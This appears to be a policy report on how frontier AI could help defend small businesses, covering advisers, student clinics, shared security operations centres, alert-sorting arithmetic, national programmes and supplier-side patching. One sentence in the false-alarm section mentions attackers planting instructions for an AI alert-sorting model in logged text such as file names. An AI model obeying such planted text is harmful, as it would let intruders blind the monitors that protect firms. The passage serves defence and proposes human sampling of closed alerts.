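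They want a government-backed effort to do three jobs in that time. One is triage, or deciding whom to help first. One approach is to equip the managed providers and cloud companies that already serve many customers. Another is to start with energy, water, transport and communications, where an attack would have the most serious consequences. Small firms would come late under the second approach, so an advisory programme for them needs its own rule. It could start with firms that hold sensitive records about other people, such as dental practices and accountants.

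Translation means turning a model into a tool that fits a particular workplace. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest testing such tools on digital twins (software copies of real control systems), then improving the tools with the people who will use them. An American health research agency is already spending more than 40 million dollars on automated patching tools for hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, because security companies have little reason to build for small, scattered customers.

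Ee and Kraprayoon propose getting the tools into use by placing engineers inside organisations, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers. They also take up an idea from Kamile Lukosiute of the research organisation GovAI for a national service programme like AmeriCorps, which recruits Americans for public service. The programme would train people to install AI tools and send those people to defenders who cannot afford to hire.

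The plan's examples are hospitals, utilities and ports, so it needs adjusting for small firms. Translation is probably cheaper, because so many small firms use the same few office packages. Distribution is much harder. An engineer who spends three months in each hospital can serve four a year. That would be far too few if the clients were twelve-person businesses, so engineers would have to make short visits instead.

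Others have called for a similar corps. In *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), published by the security research company IANS, IANS faculty member Summer Craze Fowler proposed an "AI Defense Corps" of trained defenders. IANS pointed out that none of the 116 organisations that signed a letter warning about the danger to hospitals and critical infrastructure was a hospital or water utility. NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, reports a proposal in *The Cybersecurity Talent Crisis in Rural America* to pay for students' education in return for four years' work in a rural community. The proposal is modelled on the scheme that brings doctors and nurses to rural areas.

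That could help with a long-term shortage, but its first graduates would arrive years after the head start had ended. Knapp hired people who already knew the work, on short contracts. The equivalent today would be to borrow IT technicians and teach them the AI tools, which might take weeks.

### Student clinics and accredited advisers

University cybersecurity clinics are the closest thing to extension that small firms can use now. Supervised students work for outside organisations free of charge, much as law students do in a legal clinic. At the University of Georgia, a team of four students reviews a client's systems, visits the site and writes a report with recommendations. One client, Woodward, changed his firm's password rules after receiving his report and began adding security policies to the staff handbook. The university values a team's work over a semester at 10,000 to 30,000 dollars,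 or 70,000 to 210,000 dollars for seven teams.

The students do more than run scans. Tufts Now's *The new Cybersecurity Clinic pairs computer science students with small organizations* (2024) describes a volunteer-run charity whose members, many of them overseas, shared one email system. One person had to approve every login from another country, even at night. A configuration check would have recorded only that two-factor authentication was present. The five students gave the members separate mailboxes, which kept the protection and ended the night-time approvals.

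Clinic students at Tufts commit to about ten hours a week, so five of them could spend up to 700 hours on one client over a 14-week semester. They spend much of that time learning, which is part of a clinic's purpose.

The clinics therefore help only a modest number of organisations. Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports that 56 clinics supported 713 organisations in 2025, about 13 each. Nearly half of those organisations served critical infrastructure sectors, which include schools and local governments, so small firms were at most a little over half. A later announcement, *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026), gives a five-year total of just over 900 organisations. That leaves fewer than 200 for the other years combined, so either 2025 was exceptional or the two counts use different definitions. The clinics have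 received more than $25 million, roughly $28,000 for each organisation on the larger count, though that money also trained 3,700 students.

Britain's regional Cyber Resilience Centres reach far more firms but give each one less help. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the network's own figures, puts membership at 33,764, with about 900 small and medium-sized firms joining each month. Firms join through people their owners already know, much as Knapp's farmers did through merchants and bankers. L'Oréal, for example, briefed about 95 of its business managers to introduce security training to more than 7,000 salons. But the network's students did hands-on work for only 29 firms between April and June 2026, a rate at which helping every existing member would take about 290 years.

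Clinic researchers want more of this hands-on work because of frontier AI. Sarah Powazek of the University of California, Berkeley, said in StateScoop's *AI-charged cyber threats are especially tough for small organizations* that frontier AI's effect on small organisations is "very, very different" from the national debate, which is mostly about export controls and China. Cleaveland's plan would expand the clinics and state volunteer corps, and link them to shared centres that get early access to defensive models. New clinics are still opening. NYU Law cited Claude Mythos Preview when it announced one in 2026, but that clinic is for schools, charities and health clinics rather than firms.

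Accredited advisers offer paid professional help instead. Under the NCSC's Cyber Advisor scheme, consultants must pass an independent assessment of their technical knowledge, practical skill and ability to work with small organisations. IASME, which runs the scheme with the NCSC, says in *NCSC Assured Cyber Advisors* that firms with fewer than 250 staff can get a free half-hour consultation, followed by a priced proposal for putting in place Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard.

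Recruitment to the UK's Cyber Advisor scheme has been slow. Cyber Exchange's *NCSC Strengthens UK Cyber Resilience Through Cyber Advisor Scheme* (2025) reported that the scheme took 16 months to reach 100 advisers. In SC Media UK's *UK Pushes Experts to Join Cyber Advisor Program*, the scheme's leader said that consultants knew little about it and were unsure what they would gain.

The United States already has a network of general business advisers and is teaching them some security. Government Technology's *Small Business Cybersecurity Training Program Scales Nationwide* says that more than 235 advisers from the country's 1,200 small business development centres have taken the security course. In West Virginia, 17 trained coaches serve 118,045 small businesses, nearly 7,000 each. (The American definition of a small business goes up to 499 staff.) Many advisers have hesitated to raise security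 because it can take up a whole session. Farm advisers are starting to cover security too, and NC State Extension now includes it in its work with farmers.

### One AI-assisted visit

Suppose an adviser visits a joinery business with 12 staff, cloud email, a few laptops and a computer-controlled cutting machine. The owner first signs a permission form and creates a temporary account for the adviser, which the owner will delete afterwards. The account is temporary because an adviser who kept the passwords of 80 firms would be a very attractive target for attackers.

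The visit starts with an inventory, because the firm probably has none. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reports that many small public bodies struggle with their inventories too. A model drafts a list of devices and programs from the router's records and the email system's list of logins. Meanwhile, the adviser walks round the building to find devices the model cannot detect, such as a switched-off laptop in the storeroom, and asks who uses them.

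Next, software scans for systems that strangers can reach from the internet, and the model compares the settings and program versions with known weaknesses. It finds that email accounts have no second login step and that the cutting machine has a modem left on permanently for the manufacturer's engineers.

The adviser then ranks the fixes by how much expected loss each one prevents per hour of work. Suppose switching off the modem between services would save 150 pounds a year in expected losses and take 15 minutes, or 600 pounds per hour of work. Adding a second login step would save 400 pounds and take two hours, or 200 pounds per hour. Rebuilding the old laptop would save 100 pounds and take four hours, or 25 pounds per hour. The modem comes first, and the firm should probably recycle the laptop instead of rebuilding it. The savings are guesses, but fairly large errors in them would not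 change the order.

The adviser makes the fixes on site with the firm's staff. An AI agent can change the email settings in minutes, but someone has to help the joiner who has no smartphone, and check with the machine's manufacturer before touching the modem. The adviser also tests the backup by restoring a file from it.

A month later the adviser repeats the scan remotely and compares the results. If an engineer has switched the modem back on, or a new employee has no second login step, the adviser can deal with it by phone.

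### How many firms could advisers reach?

A simple sum gives the capacity of such a programme:

firms reached per year = *A* × *H* / *h*

where *A* is the number of advisers, *H* is the hours each can spend on firms in a year and *h* is the hours each firm needs. With 500 advisers, 1,600 hours a year and 40 hours a firm, each adviser handles 40 firms and the programme reaches 20,000. The table splits those 40 hours by task and shows one way that AI could halve them. All the hours are illustrative.

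| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions, permission and travel | 6 | 6 |
| Inventory | 10 | 3 |
| Scan and settings check | 8 | 2 |
| Ranking and report | 6 | 2 |
| Making the fixes | 7 | 5 |
| Return check | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

At 20 hours a firm, the same 500 advisers reach 40,000 firms. Nearly all the time saved comes from the inventory, the scan and the report. If AI cut the time for those three tasks to zero, each firm would still take 13 hours, and the programme would reach about 61,500 firms. Better models cannot raise that total much further unless firms also let them make the fixes and do without the visit.

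In *NCSC's Cyber Advisor scheme milestone*, Catherine H compares the scheme's first 100 advisers with the 5.6 million small organisations that the NCSC counts in the UK.

| | Firms reached per year | Share of 5.6 million | Years to reach them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a firm | 20,000 | 0.36% | 280 |
| 20 hours a firm | 40,000 | 0.71% | 140 |
| 13 hours a firm | 61,500 | 1.1% | 91 |

The official count of 5.6 million firms overstates the task because it includes people who work alone, many of whom need little more than automatic updates and a second login step. If one in four firms employs anybody, 1.4 million remain. At 20 hours a firm, 500 advisers would take 35 years to reach them all, and doing it in one year would take 17,500 advisers.

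Money is a smaller obstacle than time. If an adviser costs 80,000 pounds a year including overheads, 500 advisers cost 40 million pounds a year. That is 2,000 pounds a firm without AI and 1,000 pounds with it, plus a fairly small amount for computing.

Knapp's agents got round the same limit by sending most farmers instructions by post. If each visited firm led two others to make the same changes, using written instructions and a remote scan, the total would rise from 40,000 firms to 120,000, or about 9% of those with staff. But a government would first have to find the 500 advisers. The Cyber Advisor scheme took 16 months to find 100, and at that pace 500 would take nearly seven years.

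## Pool the defence in shared operations centres

An adviser leaves after a day or two, and every additional 40 to 80 firms need another one. A shared security operations centre, with a team and software that watch for intrusions, partly avoids that limit because the same people can watch many firms at once.

The best argument for sharing an operations centre is the cost of staffing it around the clock. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 people working 1,600 hours each. If an analyst costs as much as an adviser, 80,000 pounds a year, the staff cost about 440,000 pounds a year, excluding software. A small joinery business could not pay that, but 1,000 firms could pay 440 pounds each.

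A centre also gets defensive AI into use quickly. When a better model comes out, the centre changes one system, and none of the 1,000 office managers has to learn anything. A centre could also pass the vetting for restricted models that a dental practice would fail. The owner only has to agree once and let someone spend an hour or two connecting the firm's systems.

### What the centre does with a stolen password

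Suppose a criminal buys the email password of a bookkeeper at an accountancy practice with ten laptops. The bookkeeper never set up a second login step, so the criminal logs in at two in the morning with just the password.

The centre already has the record of that login, because its first job is to collect logs. The email service records the time, account and internet address of each login, and a small monitoring program on each laptop records which programs start. Software copies these records to the centre within minutes. The centre cannot see anything that keeps no log, such as an old cutting machine.

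The detection software then compares each event with fixed rules and with the firm's usual behaviour. It flags the login because nobody at the practice has ever logged in from that country. Four minutes later it flags a new rule in the bookkeeper's mailbox that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address.

An analyst or an AI model then sorts the alerts. A foreign login alone often means someone is on holiday, but one followed by a secret forwarding rule is urgent.

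The analyst now checks which messages the intruder opened and whether the intruder got into other accounts. The analyst also searches the other firms' logs for the same internet address and finds it at two of them, where nothing had yet looked suspicious. A firm that paid for its own monitoring could not have made that search.

The last step is containment. The centre ends the intruder's session, forces a new password and deletes the forwarding rule. In the morning it rings the owner, who has to warn any clients who might receive a fake invoice.

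### The false-alarm sum

Sorting alerts takes most of the labour because real attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 firms each produce 50 events a day, and 20 of those 50,000 events are real attacks. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other events would raise 19 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about one alert in 27 would be real.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

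(*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of events that are real (here 0.04%), *c* is the share of real events that the detector catches and *f* is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Because *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c* for the workload. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.5% would remove 250 alerts a day, while catching every real event would add one.

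A firm on its own would face the same ratio. It would get an alert about every two days and a real one about every 53 days, and most owners would have stopped reading them by the time a real one arrived. A shared centre's alerts are no more accurate, but they go to someone whose job is to read them.

At 15 minutes each, 519 alerts a day take 130 hours, or the work of about 30 analysts over a year, which costs nearly 2,400 pounds a firm. Suppose an AI model reads each alert first, closes 90% of the false ones, and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. These percentages are illustrative too. The table also shows a more sensitive detector, which catches 99% of real events but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

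| | Alerts a day for people to read | Real attacks among them | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 519 | 19.0 | 130 |
| Detector, then AI sorting | 68 | 18.1 | 17 |
| More sensitive detector, then AI sorting | 269 | 18.8 | 67 |

With AI sorting, people need only 17 hours a day to read the first detector's alerts, less than one desk staffed around the clock can provide. The cost falls to 440 pounds a firm, as in the night-shift calculation, and the desk could serve about 1,400 firms if alerts arrived evenly.

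Using AI to save staff time means missing about one more attack a day across the 1,000 firms. Pairing the AI with the more sensitive detector avoids most of those extra misses and still halves the hours. Without AI, that detector would produce about 2,500 alerts a day, far too many for staff to read. A centre can therefore use AI either to save staff time or to detect more attacks, and one under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to take all of the gain as savings.

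The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are random, which is optimistic. An attacker who imitates an ordinary employee may fool both the detector and the model. Attackers can also plant instructions for the model in text they control that ends up in logs, such as file names. A sensible centre would have people check a random sample of the alerts the model closes.

### Who may act on the firm's machines?

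Reading logs quickly does little good if the centre must wait until nine o'clock for the owner's permission to act. A short calculation can help owners decide which actions to authorise in advance.

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra loss from leaving a real intruder alone until someone answers the phone, and *D* the cost of interrupting the firm for nothing. Acting at once is better on average when *p* × *L* is more than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to

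*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose waiting would cost 5,000 pounds if the attack is real. Cutting off one laptop by mistake overnight costs perhaps 50 pounds, so the centre should do it whenever *p*, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1%. Even an unsorted alert, at 3.7%, is above that threshold. Shutting down a shop's payment system by mistake on a Saturday might cost 2,000 pounds, which raises the threshold to 29%. An alert that AI sorting has kept is real about 27% of the time, so the centre should phone somebody first.

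The owner can turn this into a page of instructions when the firm joins, listing what the centre may do at any hour, what needs a phone call, and two numbers to ring. The page must also cover what happens if nobody answers. An owner who prefers to authorise nothing can still join, but will get little more than an early warning by phone.

Britain's planned national system seems to take a similar approach. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the AI agents are to work under the control and authority of their owners, first finding weaknesses and later fixing them automatically. That makes responsibility clear at a bank with a security team, but the owner of a twelve-person firm has little real control until someone has explained the choices.

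### What a centre can do from outside

Some useful services need no software inside the firm. One is outside scanning, in which a computer checks the firm's internet addresses for anything strangers can reach, much as an attacker would. Another is filtering harmful web addresses. When someone clicks a link, their computer looks up the site's location in a directory service called the domain name system. A filtering version of that service gives no location for sites known to belong to criminals, so the page never loads. The firm usually only has to change a setting on its router.

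| Service | What the firm must do | What the operator sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scanning | Confirm its internet addresses | Whatever any stranger could see | Weak passwords on cloud accounts, anything behind the firewall |
| Web-address filtering | Change one setting | Which sites the firm looks up | Attacks that use new or legitimate sites |
| Monitoring | Install software and share logs | Logins, programs, sometimes file names | Equipment that keeps no logs |
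| Testing inside the network | Let a program attempt break-ins | Weaknesses and the routes between them | Attacks that rely on fooling staff |

The US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, says it offers defence contractors, including small suppliers, free filtering, outside scanning, secret threat information and automated penetration testing. According to NSA, the scanning service lists what the supplier has on the internet, checks it for weaknesses, and ranks first the ones attackers are already exploiting. With that ranking, a small firm's office manager can skip most of the list.

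To join, a firm starts an application on the agency's website, confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement. In a leaflet from NSA (2024), one supplier reports setting up its firewall for the services within fifteen minutes, though it presumably already had a firewall and somebody who understood it.

Penetration testing means attempting a break-in, with permission, to find weak points. The NSA's version runs inside the supplier's network, so it requires much more trust than a scan. The NSA uses a commercial product called NodeZero, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, which reports on a talk by Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's defence of these suppliers. The programme began with 200 organisations in 2024 and grew to 1,000 in 2025. In its first year it found 50,000 weaknesses in 20,000 hours of testing, and suppliers had dealt with 70% of them, according to SC Media's *Free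 NSA cyber services program expands* (2025).

If all of that testing was at the first 200 organisations, each received about 100 hours of it and learned of 250 weaknesses on average. A human tester could hardly do that much for such small companies at a reasonable fee. Each supplier still had about 75 weaknesses open, and the count does not separate trivial faults from those that would give an attacker access to the whole network.

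It is also unclear how far the 70% would carry over to other firms. The NSA's leaflet matches each service to the security rules that defence suppliers have to meet, so a supplier that ignores its results may be risking its contracts, a reason to act that a joinery business doesn't have. Other programmes may learn more from how suppliers hear of the offer. bwtech, a business park at a Maryland university, tells tenants with defence work that they are entitled to the services, which is a more credible introduction than an email from the NSA.

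### One centre, many keys

A centre that can log in to 1,000 firms is a much better target than any one of them. Suppose it cuts each firm's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1%, preventing ten break-ins a year. If an attacker who took over the centre could get into all 1,000 firms, a 1% yearly chance of a takeover would cancel that benefit. The firms would also all be hit at once, and there would not be enough technicians to repair all their systems.

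The centre can limit this by splitting its clients into groups with separate passwords and staff. If a break-in exposed only 100 firms, the centre would still be worth having until the yearly chance of a break-in reached 10%. The centre can also have read-only access to most firms' logs and require a second person's approval for any change. Approval slows the response, so it makes sense to exempt minor, reversible steps. Scanning firms from outside carries the least of this risk because the operator holds no credentials for their systems, though a list of every exposed firm in the country would still be very useful to a criminal.

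Owners may be more worried about the operator. Logs record who worked late, which clients the firm writes to and which websites staff visit. An owner who has been lax about tax or working-hours rules may not want a government office to have this information, and an honest owner may dislike it just as much. The growth of the NSA's programme to 1,000 suppliers is weak evidence that firms will accept a government operator, since those firms already do business with the military. A university, non-profit or private company could hold the logs instead and give the state only what it needs to warn others, such as an attacker's internet address.

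### The MS-ISAC and the end of free membership

The largest American example is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. It serves state and local governments rather than firms, but many of its members are as short of staff as a small business. Federal funding began in 2005 and paid for threat information, help after incidents and a security operations centre that was free to members, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), lists further services such as monitoring members' internet addresses and analysing suspicious files.

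In March 2025 CISA announced a 10 million dollar cut. Emergency funding kept the MS-ISAC going until the end of September, as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported, and then members had to pay. NACo said the cut was just under half of the centre's budget, which implies a total budget of a little over 20 million dollars, or roughly 1,100 dollars a member.

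That is cheap, partly because most members received much less than full monitoring. The centre now collects data from nearly 1,100 network sensors and about 400,000 computers. It has 5,618 members left, so at most one in five can have a network sensor. Many of the others have probably received only alerts, advice and web-address filtering.

The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding stopped. By mid-June 2026 it had lost about 70% of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Its membership among states and territories fell from all 56 to 23. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, called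 keeping almost half the states a huge success, given how little time they had to budget.

The members who stayed did so largely because somebody else paid. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reports that eleven states had bought membership for all their local governments by February. Fifteen had done so by June, covering 2,895 organisations, more than half of the remaining members. Of the 1,592 members with budgets under 25 million dollars, 254 had a free or discounted place. A centre for small firms could sell one membership to a trade association or chamber of commerce to cover all its members, though they would all leave if the association stopped paying.

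It's harder to say how much protection the departing members lost. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* judged the effect on its threat intelligence to be minimal overall, and Cybersecurity Dive reported only slight dips in the data the centre collects. One explanation is that most of the 70% of members who left were probably supplying little of that data. Another is that many had not really left, because thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled, and the centre had only recently started to disconnect them, beginning with those that used few services. Under either explanation, the quality of the intelligence doesn't show how towns that no longer receive it are faring.

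CISA promised to fill the gap (Help Net Security, *CISA says it will fill the gap*), but the government has since shrunk the agency considerably. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the MS-ISAC, had been spending about a million dollars a month of its own money. Its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* explains that it cannot fund the people and equipment for a round-the-clock operations centre without predictable income. The Center cut staff and automated work such as welcoming new members, who now take a guided tour of a website. It is also testing AI through a training pilot with OpenAI.

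### Student analysts in Texas, price caps in Japan

A 2021 Texas law allowed regional operations centres on public university campuses. Angelo State University, in the west of the state, opened the first, and the University of Texas campuses at Austin and in the Rio Grande Valley followed. Students work shifts alongside professional staff, monitoring the networks of local public bodies such as counties and school districts, which pay nothing.

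These centres use students better than clinics do in one respect, because a student on shift reads alerts from dozens of clients while a clinic team spends a semester on one. They also train analysts in places that have few. The centres do not serve private firms, and extending them would raise the question of whether the people who monitor a county's systems should also see a local shop's logins. AI that sorts alerts may also take away the simple ones that students learn on.

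Japan's scheme, *Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai* (roughly "cyber security helper squad"), is the closest match to the problem because the government designed it for small firms from the start. The economy ministry ran trials from 2019, and since 2021 a government agency, the IPA, has approved packages that private companies sell. Each package must include a single place to call, round-the-clock monitoring, help after an incident and simple insurance towards the cost of that help.

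The agency caps the price of the standard packages at 10,000 yen a month (roughly 65 dollars) for a box that monitors the firm's network, and 2,000 yen a month per computer for software. The two caps are equal for a firm with five computers. The state sets the standard and private companies run the centres, so the government need not hold anyone's logs. Insurance also gives the seller a reason to respond well, if the seller shares the cost of a bad outcome.

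About 1,000 firms joined the first round of trials, which produced roughly 900 alerts. The companies running the trials judged about 130 of these serious enough to act on, or around one in seven, compared with one in 27 in the false-alarm calculation. Firms averaged less than one alert each over the whole trial, compared with one every two days in the calculation. An operator can make a detector this quiet by setting it to ignore doubtful events, but it will then miss some attacks, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many. Still, about one firm in eight had a problem that needed attention, assuming that few had more than one, and many of the owners had probably thought their firms were too small to have any.

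With the price capped at 10,000 yen a month, a seller cannot afford to send an engineer across the country very often, so it has an incentive to sell to firms near its offices and handle the rest by phone. AI sorting should ease this problem without raising the cap, because it reduces the hours of work each subscription requires.

### Britain's vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield

Britain is building two publicly funded programmes, though neither is quite a shared operations centre for small firms. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced 70 million pounds for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV), which will use AI tools to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy. Another 60 million pounds, including a 25 million pound fund for British AI and security companies, goes to Cyber Shield, a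 system of AI agents for national cyber defence that the NCSC had outlined in July.

Cyber Shield is the more ambitious of the two. The NCSC wants "red" agents, which look for ways in, to work alongside "blue" agents, which defend. The agency's reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, is that attackers can now do some things in minutes that used to take weeks. Lagonsin's *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (2026) lists six main functions, including scanning networks nationwide and fixing faults automatically.

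Small firms will probably wait a long time for the national system. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* reports that the scanning will start with government and critical sectors. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, hopes to have the system operating within five years, which is far longer than any estimate of the head start. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that the Treasury had given no date for deploying the tools and had not said how far they would act without human oversight.

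There is some evidence that the technical part works. Two government pilots of frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the government owned those systems and employed people who could change them.

NERV could help small firms sooner. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) places it inside the NCSC and gives it the job of keeping a national picture of weaknesses, including those in the wider economy. Outside scanning suits that job because firms would not need to sign up first. Spread across the roughly 1.4 million small organisations with employees, the entire 70 million pounds would come to 50 pounds each, which could pay for many scans but not for an analyst's time.

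A scanner finds an internet address, though, and the centre has to work out which firm is using it. A workshop whose cutting machine uses a mobile modem appears under the phone company's name, and a small office on ordinary broadband appears under its internet provider's. Those companies would have to pass the warning on, and the business owner might well take it for a scam.

The NCSC already has a partial answer in Early Warning, a free service that notifies UK organisations of malicious activity. Registered firms have given their contact details and know to expect messages. Larger organisations that sign the government's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge must register, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains, but a joinery business has no such prompt. The government could put the form where owners already go, such as the annual company filing, with registration selected by default.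 Even then, a warning that a modem is open to the internet helps only if someone at the workshop knows which machine the modem is attached to.

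## Protect small firms through their suppliers

The cutting machine's manufacturer knows which machine the modem serves. It could close the connection itself or ship its next model with the modem switched off. Warning the manufacturer could protect every workshop that bought the machine, without the owners having to understand the warning.

On this view, vouchers, advisers and shared centres are aimed at the wrong companies. Most of a small firm's security is handled by the companies that supply its email, accounting package, router and IT support. These suppliers employ people who can use a frontier model, and one fix can remove a flaw from thousands of firms at once. Suppose two engineers spend a year improving the security of a booking package with 5,000 customers. At 80,000 pounds each, the cost assumed earlier for an adviser, their work would cost 32 pounds per customer, compared with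 1,000 pounds for an AI-assisted visit.

Owners already rely on their suppliers for security. When DSIT and the Home Office asked businesses where they had looked for security advice in the past year, 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider and 1% named the NCSC. About 38% said security was not a major concern when they bought software, because they bought from established companies.

Small firms could get help through their suppliers as fixes that product makers install, as part of a managed provider's service, or through laws and insurance terms that make weak security expensive.

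### Fixes that install themselves

After a model has reviewed a software maker's code, an engineer confirms each suspected flaw, and the maker tests and releases patches. Murphy and Stone note that cloud products get patches faster than software that customers run themselves.

AI can speed up the work software makers do before they release a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives makers roughly 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. Murphy and Stone cite its figure that makers met this deadline for 96.9% of flaws. Ninety days was reasonable when attackers were slow to find the same flaws, but it looks long now.

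It can also repair the open-source code that many commercial products share. ITPro reported in June 2026 that more than 30 open-source projects, including the programming language Python, had joined Patch the Planet, an effort by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits to turn findings into fixes. A dental practice may depend on several of these projects without knowing it.

After a shared software component is fixed, manufacturers still have to update every product that contains it. Murphy and Stone describe Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption software used by much of the web. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers installed it quickly. Owners of industrial controllers and firewalls that contained the same code had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own product. That took weeks, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business,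 the update never came.

| What the firm uses | Who installs the fix | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud email or accounts | The supplier | Weak passwords and settings remain the firm's problem |
| Laptops and browsers | The device itself | Nobody restarts it, or the version is too old for updates |
| Router, firewall or remote-access box | Often the owner or IT provider | Nobody knows that an update exists |
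| Machine run by an old computer | The machine's maker, if it still trades | The update may stop the machine |
| Custom software | Whoever wrote it | That person has moved on |

An accountancy practice with everything in the cloud has almost all its systems in the top two rows, so its suppliers could provide most of its protection. A workshop may have something in every row. The middle row matters for both, because routers and firewalls face the internet, where attackers look first. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in such edge devices.

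Automatic updates carry a risk of their own. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, another security company, disrupted airports around the world. A maker can limit the damage by sending each patch to a few customers first and to everyone else a day later, but the wait leaves everyone else exposed. Releasing to all of them at once is better when

*q* × *L* > *f* × *D*

where *q* is the chance that an attacker breaks into a waiting firm during that day, *L* is what the break-in costs the firm, *f* is the chance that the patch is faulty and *D* is what a faulty patch costs the firm. Suppose one patch in 200 is faulty and costs a firm 500 pounds in lost work, so that the right-hand side is 2.50 pounds. If a break-in costs 5,000 pounds, the maker should skip the trial whenever *q* is above 1 in 2,000.

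When attackers needed weeks to turn a patch into an attack, *q* on the first day was close to zero and a trial was clearly worthwhile. That may no longer be true for a serious flaw in a firewall. But the formula favours haste slightly too much, because a bad update stops every customer on the same morning, when there are too few technicians to help them all.

### AI inside a managed provider's service

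Many small firms rely on a managed provider to look after the items in the lower rows of the table. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 48% of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with staff have an external security provider, so about 670,000 firms could get better protection without signing up for anything new. The 500 advisers in the earlier example would need 17 years to visit that many.

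But having a provider does not always protect a firm much. Only 32% of businesses said they used a security monitoring tool, so at least a third of those with a provider reported no monitoring. Some respondents may not have known what their provider runs. Others probably pay a provider only to set up laptops and reset passwords.

OpenAI's partner programme, which began in June 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to put a frontier model into these services. By August CyberScoop had reported partnerships with 16 large security companies, and in September OpenAI counted more than 35 products and partner-run services. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two kinds of partnership. In a product integration, the model works inside a tool that customers already have. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the result. Managed services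 suit a firm with no security specialist much better.

Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, cite the evidence, and guide repairs that an analyst reviews. Elastic uses them to sort alerts. Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors, uses them to decide which flaws are urgent and to plan how to block an attack before it reaches the site. Blocking attacks this way could protect a small firm's website even if the firm had not installed the patch.

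Much of the rest is aimed at larger customers. At least five of the 16 uses that OpenAI highlights concern the security of AI systems, such as checking the add-ons that AI agents install, but only 21% of British businesses have adopted any AI tools.

A local IT company with five staff and 100 clients will probably get access to the models through a product it resells, because OpenAI approves partners individually. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advises managed providers to define which customers' systems the models may access before adding the models to a service. OpenAI has not published how many small firms the partners' AI features reach.

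### One stolen credential

Managed providers need access to their clients' systems, and so do the companies that sell tools to those providers. Many providers use software from ConnectWise, including a service that backs up clients' Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026 an attacker stole a credential belonging to that service. Palmer (2026), in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, explains that two-factor authentication didn't help because the backup program signs in without a person or a phone. Anyone with the credential could reach the same emails, files and staff directories as the backup service.

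IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) gives a timeline from the security company Huntress. On 13 and 14 October someone tried to guess passwords at four law firms from the attacker's internet address, but Huntress saw no successful login. The next morning someone at the same address used the stolen ConnectWise credential to move through client accounts a few seconds apart. By the evening of 16 October Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) later put the total at almost 1,000.

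Palmer reports that in at least one account the attacker took full administrator rights and tried to change the permissions of the managed provider's own software and of Huntress's security product. ConnectWise had found no sign at that stage that anyone had taken backup data, but it shut down three services, which cut off several thousand managed providers. In *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), Robert Cioffi, who runs a managed provider in New York State, said the final victims were small businesses on Main Street.

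Cioffi had been through a worse attack in 2021, when hackers exploited Kaseya, another maker of tools for managed providers, and infected all 80 of Cioffi's clients with ransomware. Most of the clients' machines were working again after 17 days, thanks to volunteers from other providers. If attackers had hit a few hundred providers that hard at once, there might have been no volunteers to spare.

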